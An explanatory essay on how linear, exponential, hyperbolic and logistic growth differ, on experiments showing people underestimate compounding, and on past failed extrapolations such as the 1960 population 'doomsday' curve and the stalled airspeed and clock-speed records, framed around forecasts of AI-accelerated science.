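# Exponential Trends and Finite Complexity: How People Misjudge Compounding Progress in AI-Driven Science

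## What do exponential growth and finite complexity mean?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, and so do many epidemics in their early weeks. Each period's growth adds to the base for the next, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Finite complexity has no settled technical meaning, but it describes the idea that there is a limit to what anyone can discover in a field or how far they can improve something.

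Both ideas figure in a disagreement about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect science. AI systems do a growing share of research, including research on AI, and some people expect scientific understanding to grow exponentially as a result. Others expect growth to slow because the easy discoveries run out, experiments can be sped up only so much, or a field nears its limits.

The public argument is mostly about curves. AI companies point to steady doublings and bet on more. The news site Axios, in *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025), countered that "every exponential curve eventually flattens". Its example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which ran into the physics of heat at the atomic scale. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve), grants that exponentials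 end but replies that this doesn't tell anyone when they will. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Axios also leaves open how many doublings remain. That number matters because two more doublings multiply a quantity by four, while ten more multiply it by about a thousand.

### Four kinds of growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage in every period. Axios explains the word more loosely, as a number that keeps going up faster, which is how most people use it but also describes many other curves. A falling stone, for example, covers more ground each second than in the second before, but its distance grows with the square of the time, so the percentage gain shrinks every second.

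N is the quantity, N0 is its starting value, t is the time in years, and dN/dt is the speed of growth, or how much N is gaining per year at a given moment. Four rules for that speed give the four curves that matter most in this debate.

- **Linear growth** adds the same amount every year: dN/dt = c, which gives N = N0 + ct.
- **Exponential growth** adds an amount in proportion to what is already there: dN/dt = rN, which gives N = N0·e^(rt).
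- **Hyperbolic growth** adds more than in proportion: dN/dt = aN^(1+k) with k above zero, which gives N = (N0^(−k) − akt)^(−1/k).
- **Logistic growth**, the standard S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and has a brake that tightens as N nears a ceiling K: dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), which gives N = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1)·e^(−rt)).

In the table all four start at 100. The first three begin by gaining 10 a year, and the logistic, with its ceiling at 1,000, begins by gaining 9. (The constants are c = 10, r = 0.1, a = 0.001 and k = 1.)

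| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 | 119 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 | 155 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 | 215 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | infinite | 232 |
| 20 | 300 | 739 | – | 451 |
| 40 | 500 | 5,460 | – | 858 |
| 60 | 700 | 40,343 | – | 978 |

After two years the four values are within six points of each other, which is one reason early data provide little information about a ceiling. After forty years the exponential is more than six times the logistic.

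On ordinary axes, the linear case is a straight line, the exponential curve keeps getting steeper, the hyperbolic curve rises without limit as it approaches year 10, and the logistic curve is S-shaped. The logistic curve stops steepening and begins to flatten at its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. In the table, this is a height of 500, reached in year 22.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Linear growth becomes a curve that gradually flattens, while hyperbolic growth still curves upward toward its vertical asymptote. Logistic growth loses its S shape and flattens from the start because its percentage growth rate is always falling. That rate reaches half of r at the inflection point of the original S-curve.

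Whether a trend is described as linear or exponential can depend on the axis. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted curves to several measures of AI ability. One was the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate (here 50%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch fitted its curves to the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line through the logged figures means exponential growth in actual hours, and an exponential curve through them means double exponential growth, which is far steeper. A reader who takes "linear trend" in such an analysis to mean a few extra minutes of task length each year has badly misread it.

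### From a growth rate to a doubling time

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each period stands at (1 + g)^t times its starting value after t periods. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

Growth of 10% a year means a doubling every 7.3 years, and growth of 2% a year a doubling every 35. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends a shortcut, the rule of 72: divide 72 by the percentage. That gives 7.2 and 36 years, close enough for most purposes. The rule fails at high rates. Something that grows by 100% a year doubles in exactly one year, and the rule puts it at 0.72. (The exponential in the table compounds continuously at a rate of 0.1, which comes to 10.5% over a full year and a doubling time of 6.9 years.)

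Kucharski also suggests counting in doublings. If cases of a disease have gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, they will reach 8,000 after three more doublings, or three weeks if the growth rate holds, even though that number looks remote. His other example is a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute and fills the stadium in about 46 minutes. Ten minutes before it is full, the water takes up about a thousandth of the space.

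The curves in the table also differ in their doubling times. The exponential curve doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbolic curve takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 the second and 1.25 the third. The logistic curve takes 8.1, 9.8 and 17.9 years for its first three doublings, which bring it to 800, and it never doubles again.

### Why a hyperbola reaches infinity and an exponential does not

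Under exponential growth, ln N = ln N0 + rt, so the logarithm of N rises in a straight line forever. N will pass any given number on a date we can calculate, but it is finite on every date.

For the hyperbolic rule, dN/dt = aN^(1+k), the trick is to separate the variables, a step that Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, set as an exercise for students. Put everything with N on one side:

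N^(−(1+k)) dN = a dt

Integrating both sides and putting in the starting value gives

N^(−k) = N0^(−k) − akt

The right-hand side starts at a positive number and falls at a constant rate, so it reaches zero at t = N0^(−k)/(ak). The left-hand side is 1/N^k, which can shrink to zero only if N grows without limit. With the table's constants, this happens at year 10.

Adding up the doubling times gives the same result. Each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. With k = 1 and a first doubling of five years, the series is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. With k = 0.1, each doubling is only about 7% shorter than the last, but the total is still finite, at roughly fifteen times the length of the first. At k = 0, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite and the curve is an ordinary exponential. Sandberg (2009) surveys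 such models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and similarly concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

The long record of the world economy looks hyperbolic. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of the equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and put k at about 0.55. The earliest doublings of output may have taken thousands of years, and the latest took from 2000 to 2019. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, Roodman explains that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, which Roodman acknowledges would violate the laws of physics. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues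 had fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and theirs reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

Some growth formulas reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field takes this infinity literally. The usual view, he writes, is that the model stops matching reality some time before that date but may still describe an enormous rise until then. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if dN/dt = N·log N, then N grows as a double exponential, which is finite at all times. Evidence that growth is faster than exponential therefore doesn't settle whether it would become infinite by a certain year.

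### Inputs, outputs and understanding

So far N could have been any quantity, but people arguing about science tend to change what it measures partway through. N can measure inputs, such as researchers, money and computing power, or outputs, such as papers, patents and AI systems' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). It can also measure understanding, meaning what people can explain and predict that they couldn't before. Most people who ask whether science is speeding up care mainly about understanding.

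Exponential growth in inputs can produce almost any pattern of growth in outputs. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every ten years. If discoveries rise with the square root of the number of researchers, they also grow exponentially, but double only every twenty years. If instead each doubling of the workforce adds the same number of discoveries to the total, the total grows linearly. François Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that real science works this way, with linear progress from an exponentially growing workforce. He also objects to using patent counts as evidence of exponential progress, saying they track how many people work in a field. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because patent counts nominally measure output but may reflect the size of the workforce.

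Another weakness of outputs is that the shape of their growth depends on the scale used to measure them. In Ord's example, chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, because an Elo rating is essentially a logarithm of those odds. A benchmark score in per cent can't pass 100, so it has to flatten even if the systems keep improving. As a system's accuracy approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity.

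Understanding has no agreed unit, so nobody can check the claim that "understanding will grow exponentially" until someone picks a measure, and the choice of measure may decide the answer. AI proofs are also a new reason that the gap between output and understanding is widening. Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher, counts human understanding as a core part of mathematics and points out that people have to work to gain it from an AI's proof. A thousand new proofs are a large output, but how much they add to understanding depends on how many mathematicians find the time to study them.

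### Two readings of finite complexity

People who say that a field is finite may mean that it holds a fixed number of things to discover. Once explorers had mapped the last continent, for example, there were none left to find. A fixed number limits total discoveries, and if early discoveries help people make later ones, a logistic curve is the natural way to model them.

Optimists use the idea as well as sceptics. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity*, argues that "the brain is not of infinite complexity", and concludes that exponentially growing knowledge will complete our understanding of it. The arithmetic supports his conclusion if knowledge keeps doubling, because a field in which people know 1% of what there is to know is less than seven doublings from completion. Optimists and sceptics can therefore agree that there is a finite amount to know, but differ over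 how large that amount is and how long the doublings will last.

Other people imagine an endless stock in which each item takes more effort to obtain than the last. The novelist Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, applies this to intelligence. He estimates that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure seems doubtful. If the team, at level 1, could build a machine at level 2, then by the same square law that machine should be able to build one at about level 2.8. But this step is still smaller than the one from 1 to 2, which supports the argument's main point that doubling a designer's ability less than doubles the intelligence of what it can design.

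Progress can slow drastically without any ceiling if each discovery takes more effort than the last. Suppose that effort stays constant and the speed of discovery is inversely proportional to the amount already known, so that dN/dt = b/N. Start again at 100, with a gain of 10 in the first year. Reaching 200 takes 15 years, going on to 400 takes another 60, and reaching 800 takes 240 more. Someone who lived through the second doubling could easily believe that the field had little left to discover, but N keeps growing and eventually passes every level. The value of each discovery may fall as well. Hilton notes that mathematics has an endless supply of possible theorems, but mathematicians pick the best first, and he suspects that the trillionth most interesting theorem would be about as appealing as a puzzle.

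What AI could do for science depends greatly on which reading is right. If the stock of discoveries is fixed, adding many AI researchers exhausts the field sooner without increasing the total. If discoveries instead become harder to make, more effort always produces more of them, and exponentially growing effort can even restore exponential progress at a slower pace. In the example just given, if effort doubled every ten years, knowledge would settle into doubling every twenty.

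## Do people underestimate exponential growth by instinct?

Most people are bad at judging compound growth, and psychologists have been measuring this error since the 1970s. They call it exponential growth bias, the tendency to judge exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line. In arguments about AI, people who expect the doublings to continue often suspect doubters of this bias.

In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and his colleague S. D. Sagaria showed people short series of numbers, such as a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would stand at about 22,000. About 90% of the subjects gave less than half the expected value. Teichman and Zamir (2022),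 in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it, which for this series would be under 2,200.

### A fraction of the exponent

Wagenaar and Sagaria found a simple formula that reproduced the guesses. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people extend it as if it were

y = (α·e^(βb))^x

Here β is the fraction of the true exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. Both equal 1 for someone with perfect intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that β was about 0.2 for most people who saw the numbers in a table and only about 0.04 for those who saw a graph.

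If something doubles every 7 months, it doubles about 8.57 times in five years and grows about 380-fold. A person with β = 0.2 (and α = 1) in effect counts only a fifth of those doublings, about 1.71, and expects about 3.3-fold growth. At β = 0.04, the expected growth is 27%. The error also compounds. Over the first doubling, the person with β = 0.2 expects growth of 15% instead of 100%. Over ten doublings, they expect fourfold growth when the actual growth is 1,024-fold.

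The formula allows for guesses even lower than the straight-line estimates people are commonly said to make. Adding 93 points to the pollution index every year gives 613 after five years, while the formula with β = 0.2 and α = 1 gives 402. Economists have since tried other formulas, including one that blends linear and exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that formulas of this kind are meant only to predict people's answers, not to describe how people arrive at them.

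Two follow-up experiments give some idea of how people arrive at their estimates. In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar presented population growth as a decline in square miles per person. They thought a falling series might be easier to extend because its biggest steps come first. They gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with thirty seconds for each. Among the students who had to predict a value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter gave essentially correct answers. Those who had to say when the series would reach a certain level, five years ahead, did better still. Even the weaker answers in that group were no more than about two years late.

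The gain was smaller with graphs. Another 27 students compared rising and falling curves that would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment, and in 67% of the comparisons they expected the falling curve to get there first. In the falling number series, students' guesses didn't drop fast enough, whereas a straight line would have dropped too fast. This is evidence against the idea that people simply extend a trend in a straight line.

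In the other follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. More numbers made the guesses worse. When the numbers covered five years, students who saw seven of them gave answers about a third as large as those of students who saw three. The fitted β was between −0.09 and 0.07, so the guesses hardly responded to the growth rate, and only the students' readiness to name a large number changed. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this result because they believed that people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the numbers are closer together in time. If they were right, someone who follows a trend through frequent small updates may see less growth in it than someone who checks once a year.

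### Debts, savings and the coronavirus

Outside the laboratory, most adults encounter compounding as interest. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that included a question about interest rates. They found, according to Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2016), that people who made larger errors on this question had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held less of their wealth in shares and had a lower net worth. Differences in schooling or general financial skill could also explain this pattern. Stango and Zinman later found somewhat firmer evidence from a law that required lenders to disclose the annual rate on a loan. Before disclosure, people who made larger errors paid higher rates on personal loans, but the gap narrowed afterwards.

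Levy and Tasoff wanted to know why people who misjudge compound interest don't pay for help. They asked 96 students in California 32 questions about the growth of two imaginary investments and paid up to $25 for accuracy on one question drawn at random. The students could not use calculators, but before giving their final answers they stated how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question. Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 more, but the average offer was $5.70. By this measure, 86% were overconfident, and the least skilled tended to be the most overconfident.

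In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans online to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days that had just passed, 17 to 21 March 2020. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

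An error like this could lead to deaths if people who expect few cases take few precautions. In *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures*, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) ran a worldwide online experiment to test whether the bias helps to explain the outbreak's rapid growth. In *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020), people with more of the bias were more optimistic about the economy and their own finances, and they invested more in a risky asset.

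### What makes the bias smaller

The wording of the question matters a great deal. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) questioned 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's schools and most of its shops were closed. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The students read about an imaginary country with 974 infections, where cases grow by 26% a day and so double every three days. Each student saw one of four versions of the problem.

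| What students read | What they had to estimate | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows by 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

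The growth is identical in all four versions, but among students who estimated cases, the median guess was seventeen times as high with a doubling time as with a percentage. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, with α set to 1, β rose from about 0.39 to about 0.80. A doubling time makes the calculation manageable, because thirty days at three days per doubling is ten doublings. Asking for a date makes it easier still, because a person only has to count the doublings from 974 to a million. The bias was also milder when growth was slower. At 9% a day, 65% of students who read a percentage guessed too few cases, compared with 41% of those who read the equivalent doubling time of eight days.

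Students did worst when they had to estimate the effect of a change in the growth rate. Slowing the epidemic from 26% to 9% a day would avoid about 986,000 cases in a month, but the median student estimated 8,600. When growth was expressed as doubling times, the median estimate was 82,000, less than a tenth of the correct figure. That was also well below what the students' own estimates for fast and slow growth would suggest.

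Knowing about the bias did not protect students much. In Schonger and Sele's 2021 paper, 83% of the students who estimated cases from percentages believed that most other participants had guessed too low, and 90% had guessed too low themselves. Among those who estimated cases from doubling times, the figures were 91% and 67%. The press was full of warnings about exponential growth that month, so the students had probably heard that people underestimate it. This fits with what Levy and Tasoff found about overconfidence, since people can know that an error is common and still not correct for it in their own answers.

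Working in small steps seems to help more. In two further studies, Lammers and colleagues led some participants through the arithmetic one step at a time. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* reports that these participants showed less bias and supported social distancing more than a control group did.

In an experiment reported in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy et al., 2023), logarithmic axes made it easier to predict a curve's growth but harder to read values off the chart. With ordinary axes, people read values well, but about 40% went wrong when they had to compare curves and predict their growth. When participants estimated how much further a curve would rise, they guessed too low with ordinary axes and too high with logarithmic ones.

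### Is the experimenters' answer the right one?

These experiments count a guess as wrong when it falls short of a continued exponential. That standard is open to objection for number series like those of 1975, because five numbers don't determine the next one. Wagenaar and Timmers themselves calculated where the simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers of time) through their data would lead. Fitted to three numbers, 3, 20 and 148, it reaches 737 at the point where the exponential reaches about 8,100. Fitted to five numbers covering the same stretch, it reaches 2,625, and with seven it reaches 4,035. A student who saw three numbers and answered 700 had followed a good rule, but by the experimenters' standard the answer was less than a tenth of the correct one.

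The expected answer is also hard to believe as a forecast. A pollution index that rose from 148 to 22,000 in five years would pass three million in the next five at the same rate, and something would surely have stopped it by then. Schonger and Sele note that most real examples of exponential growth face some limit, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. Wagenaar and Timmers tried to rule out this reasoning by asking for the value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Even so, some people may have answered about real pollution rather than the hypothetical pollution in the question.

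Several results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. If people saw the growth correctly but expected it to slow gradually, their guesses would start near the exponential and fall below it later. But Wagenaar and Timmers report that subjects who extended a series year by year used the same multiplier at every step, and it was too small from the start. In the table of growth curves in the previous section, the exponential reaches 165 after five years and the S-curve reaches 155, while a person with β = 0.2 would expect about 111. After forty years the S-curve has bent sharply and is at 858, but the same person would expect only 223. Guesses this low would be wrong even for growth that eventually levels off, unless the ceiling is very close.

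The Swiss students' answers also suggest that an expected slowdown doesn't explain the errors. Students who expected the epidemic to slow down would have done so whether they read a percentage or a doubling time, and they would have put the millionth case later than day 30. But the median estimate of cases was 15,000 with one wording and 256,000 with the other, and the median date was exactly right. Lammers and colleagues asked about days that had already passed, so a future slowdown can't explain those errors, though not knowing the case numbers might explain some of them. In Levy and Tasoff's study, the investments grew at a stated rate, so there was no slowdown to expect, and the students' earnings depended on their answers.

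People therefore do misperceive exponential growth, although the 1975 figures probably exaggerate the error. But expecting real growth to slow is often sensible. People forecast less change than a trend implies, whether it is rising or falling, and they do so for ordinary business figures such as sales, where many trends do fade. This habit misleads them when they assume a slowdown from the start, before there is any sign of a limit, in something that doubles every few days or months.

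### From students to experts

Most of these subjects were students or online volunteers. They worked by intuition, often with less than a minute for each problem, and usually without a calculator. People who forecast AI progress for a living have data, software and plenty of time, so the results may not apply to them.

Education alone doesn't remove the bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review of this research, cites evidence of it even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. Tools don't necessarily help either. Levy and Tasoff's students were willing to pay an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, but it did not significantly improve the answers of those who received it. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offer a likely reason by separating arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix,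 from conceptual errors, where a person doesn't know what to calculate. The amount their participants would pay for help with arithmetic had little relation to how much it would help them.

Wagenaar and Timmers divided the task into finding the rule behind a series and applying it, and concluded that people mostly go wrong in finding the rule, because they underestimate the growth factor. A trained analyst can instead calculate the growth factor by fitting a line to the logarithms of the data, which takes little intuition. The analyst still has to judge whether the trend will last. The number-series experiments did not test how well people do this, because the experimenters had decided in advance that the trend would continue.

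Intuition could still affect what an expert does with the result. Someone who calculates a 380-fold rise may find it ridiculous and lower the estimate. Someone who looks at logarithmic charts all day may err in the other direction, as Melnik-Leroy's participants did, and find enormous growth unremarkable. Both seem plausible, but experiments on students working by intuition can't show how often either happens.

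In a 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared commentary on AI to reactions in the early weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists still treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although anyone could extrapolate the case numbers. The comparison is fair to commentators who judge AI by the mistakes of current systems and ignore how fast the systems are improving, but less fair to people who accept the past doublings and give reasons why they will stop, as Axios does with the physics of chips.

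The two cases also differ in what people knew. In early 2020 epidemiologists understood why infections were doubling, and they knew the total could not exceed the population. Nobody has a comparable limit for AI. A forecaster who expects AI progress to slow may turn out to be badly wrong, as some professional forecasters have been, without having misread the growth rate.

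## Where have extrapolations of growth failed?

Some forecasters projected that growth would continue far past the point where it slowed, while others repeatedly predicted slowdowns that didn't come.

### The population forecast of 1960

The best-known failure is a curve of world population that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, fitted it to 24 population estimates covering the time of Christ to 1958.

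Biologists usually assume that a population's percentage growth rate falls as crowding increases, which gives the logistic curve. The three argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger human population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. That makes growth hyperbolic, and the constants that fitted best gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

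where t is the calendar year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling uses up half the time that remains. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

The historical estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average, which is impressive for figures that cover two thousand years. The paper calculated that Charlemagne, with the data of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own error at five and a half years and considered this reasonable because the forecast extended the record by only 4%. Measured in years, 4% is about right. But under the paper's formula, the population had doubled only about five times between year 0 and 1960, and it would have had to double infinitely many times in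 the remaining 66 years.

The exact day was a joke. The figure 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The stated error allows any date from 2021 to 2032, so the window is still open. But even with the latest date, the formula would put today's population above 30 billion, when it is actually about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

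The table sets the formula against the years in which world population passed each billion.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 7 | 12.2 |
| 2022 | 8 | 45 |

Writers disagree about when the fit broke down. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure from 1960 itself, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence from the late 1970s. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Umpleby's list of follow-ups in *Papers on World Population* includes articles in *Science* that asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target and reported in 1987 that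 population was "still ahead of schedule".

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up growth rates and totals. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.7% the formula implies. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, below the implied 2.2%. Growth had therefore fallen below the forecast by about 1980, but the early lead kept the total above the curve until the early 1990s. The annual growth rate peaked in 1968, so anyone who checked only the totals would have seen no shortfall for about 25 years after the slowdown began.

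The long record behind the forecast also didn't follow a single pattern. A later refit, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030, and a different pattern before that. On this reading, less than three centuries of data supported the trend.

Other extrapolations have similarly predicted infinite growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a hyperbola to world economic output from year 1 to 1973. The curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005, an "economic doomsday". The American historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended the idea to technology and thought. He wrote in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini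 recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

### What broke the feedback

The population hyperbola came from a loop in which more people produced more inventions, which produced more food, which supported more people. Many people in 1960 expected famine to break this loop. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought food technology would keep up for at least three more generations, and so far they have been largely right.

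The loop broke because people who could afford more children stopped having them. Birth rates fell in many countries, and the global rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The limit was social rather than a shortage of land or food, and it took effect while the population was still far below any limit the planet's resources would have imposed.

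Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and discusses taxes on families with more than two children. When the paper came out, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite and was using the equation to get attention for a warning. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, also remembers it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), and as meant to make people limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

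"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" can be read as a warning that, because the formula gives an impossible result in 2026, the pattern must end before then, and it did. The text supports this reading. It runs the formula backwards and finds a population of one person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so von Foerster and his colleagues knew that extrapolation can give impossible results. The paper recommended an average family of a little over two children. Today's world average is close to that, mostly because parents chose it, though China and some other countries used coercion. The equation could not predict when the pattern would end or why.

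Scott Alexander discussed this history in a 2019 essay that he labelled very speculative and that grew out of a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that the same loop drove the whole economy and kept shortening its doubling time until around 1960. In his account, the acceleration stopped because wealth no longer led to population growth, and machines such as tractors could replace human muscle but couldn't invent anything.

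Alexander thinks AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers. A richer world could build more AI systems, which would do more research and make the world richer still. The systems would not have to be much more intelligent than people, as long as more money kept buying more computing power for research. Alexander assumes that some other bottleneck would eventually stop the process, but thinks things could get very strange first.

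The argument is weakest where it claims that a shortage of people explains the change around 1960. Alexander himself notes that a growing share of the population went into research in the following decades, while discoveries became harder to make. Growth didn't speed up despite the extra researchers, so adding more might not speed it up either, unless their number grew faster than the difficulty. S. V. Tsirel makes an older objection to explaining invention by population size, pointing out that most inventions came from a few places in particular periods, such as Song China and Britain during the Industrial Revolution, while huge regions produced very few.

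### Airspeed and clock speed

The aircraft speed record rose for decades and then stopped rising. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in April 1939, the British Fairey Delta 2 jet reached 1,822 km/h in March 1956, and the American YF-12A reached 3,331 km/h in May 1965. Between 1939 and 1965 the record doubled about every twelve years. If that had continued, aircraft would now fly at about 110,000 km/h, nearly three times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. But the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies these records, still lists the 3,530 km/h that a Lockheed SR-71 reached on 28 July 1976.

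In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes the airspeed record as a series of engine types, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. He says the last, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. The SR-71's engine was in fact a turbojet, a jet with a spinning compressor, although at top speed it sent much of the air around its core and worked partly like a ramjet.

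The limit on that engine was physical. Air that a fast aircraft brings almost to a stop in its intake heats up, and its absolute temperature is about

T·(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the air outside and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude T is about 217 kelvin, or −56 °C. At Mach 3.2 the air going into the compressor is therefore at about 390 °C. Pilots of the SR-71 had to keep it below 427 °C, which they would have reached at about Mach 3.3.

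But faster flight was physically possible with other engines. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at more than nine times the speed of sound using a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic. Neither counts for the record, which is for piloted aircraft that take off under their own power. The record stayed at its 1976 level because nobody paid for a faster aircraft of that kind. Satellites could do much of the SR-71's spying, and passengers gained little from higher speeds, which made flights much more expensive.

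Kurzweil gives a common reply to people who expect trends to level off. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues, as Fisher and Severini explain, that every technology builds on the last, so that a "cascade of S-curves" adds up to steady exponential growth. Airspeed grew this way through several kinds of engine. The cascade then stopped, although faster engines were possible, because a new technology needs customers as well as inventors.

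Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, hit a different kind of limit. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz (66 million steps a second) in 1993, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (3.8 billion steps a second) in late 2004, a doubling every two years. At that pace, desktop chips would have run at about 3,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest one Intel sold that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

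Heat was the reason. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. Suppose engineers make every dimension smaller by a factor s. Capacitance and voltage both fall by s, and the clock can run s times as fast, so each transistor uses 1/s² as much power. Since s² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre doesn't change.

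The recipe works only if the voltage keeps falling. By the early 2000s engineers could hardly lower it further, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives s² times as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead. The limit on clock speed was physical, but exactly where it fell depended on how much customers would pay for cooling. Hobbyists have pushed processors past 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, which is impractical in a laptop.

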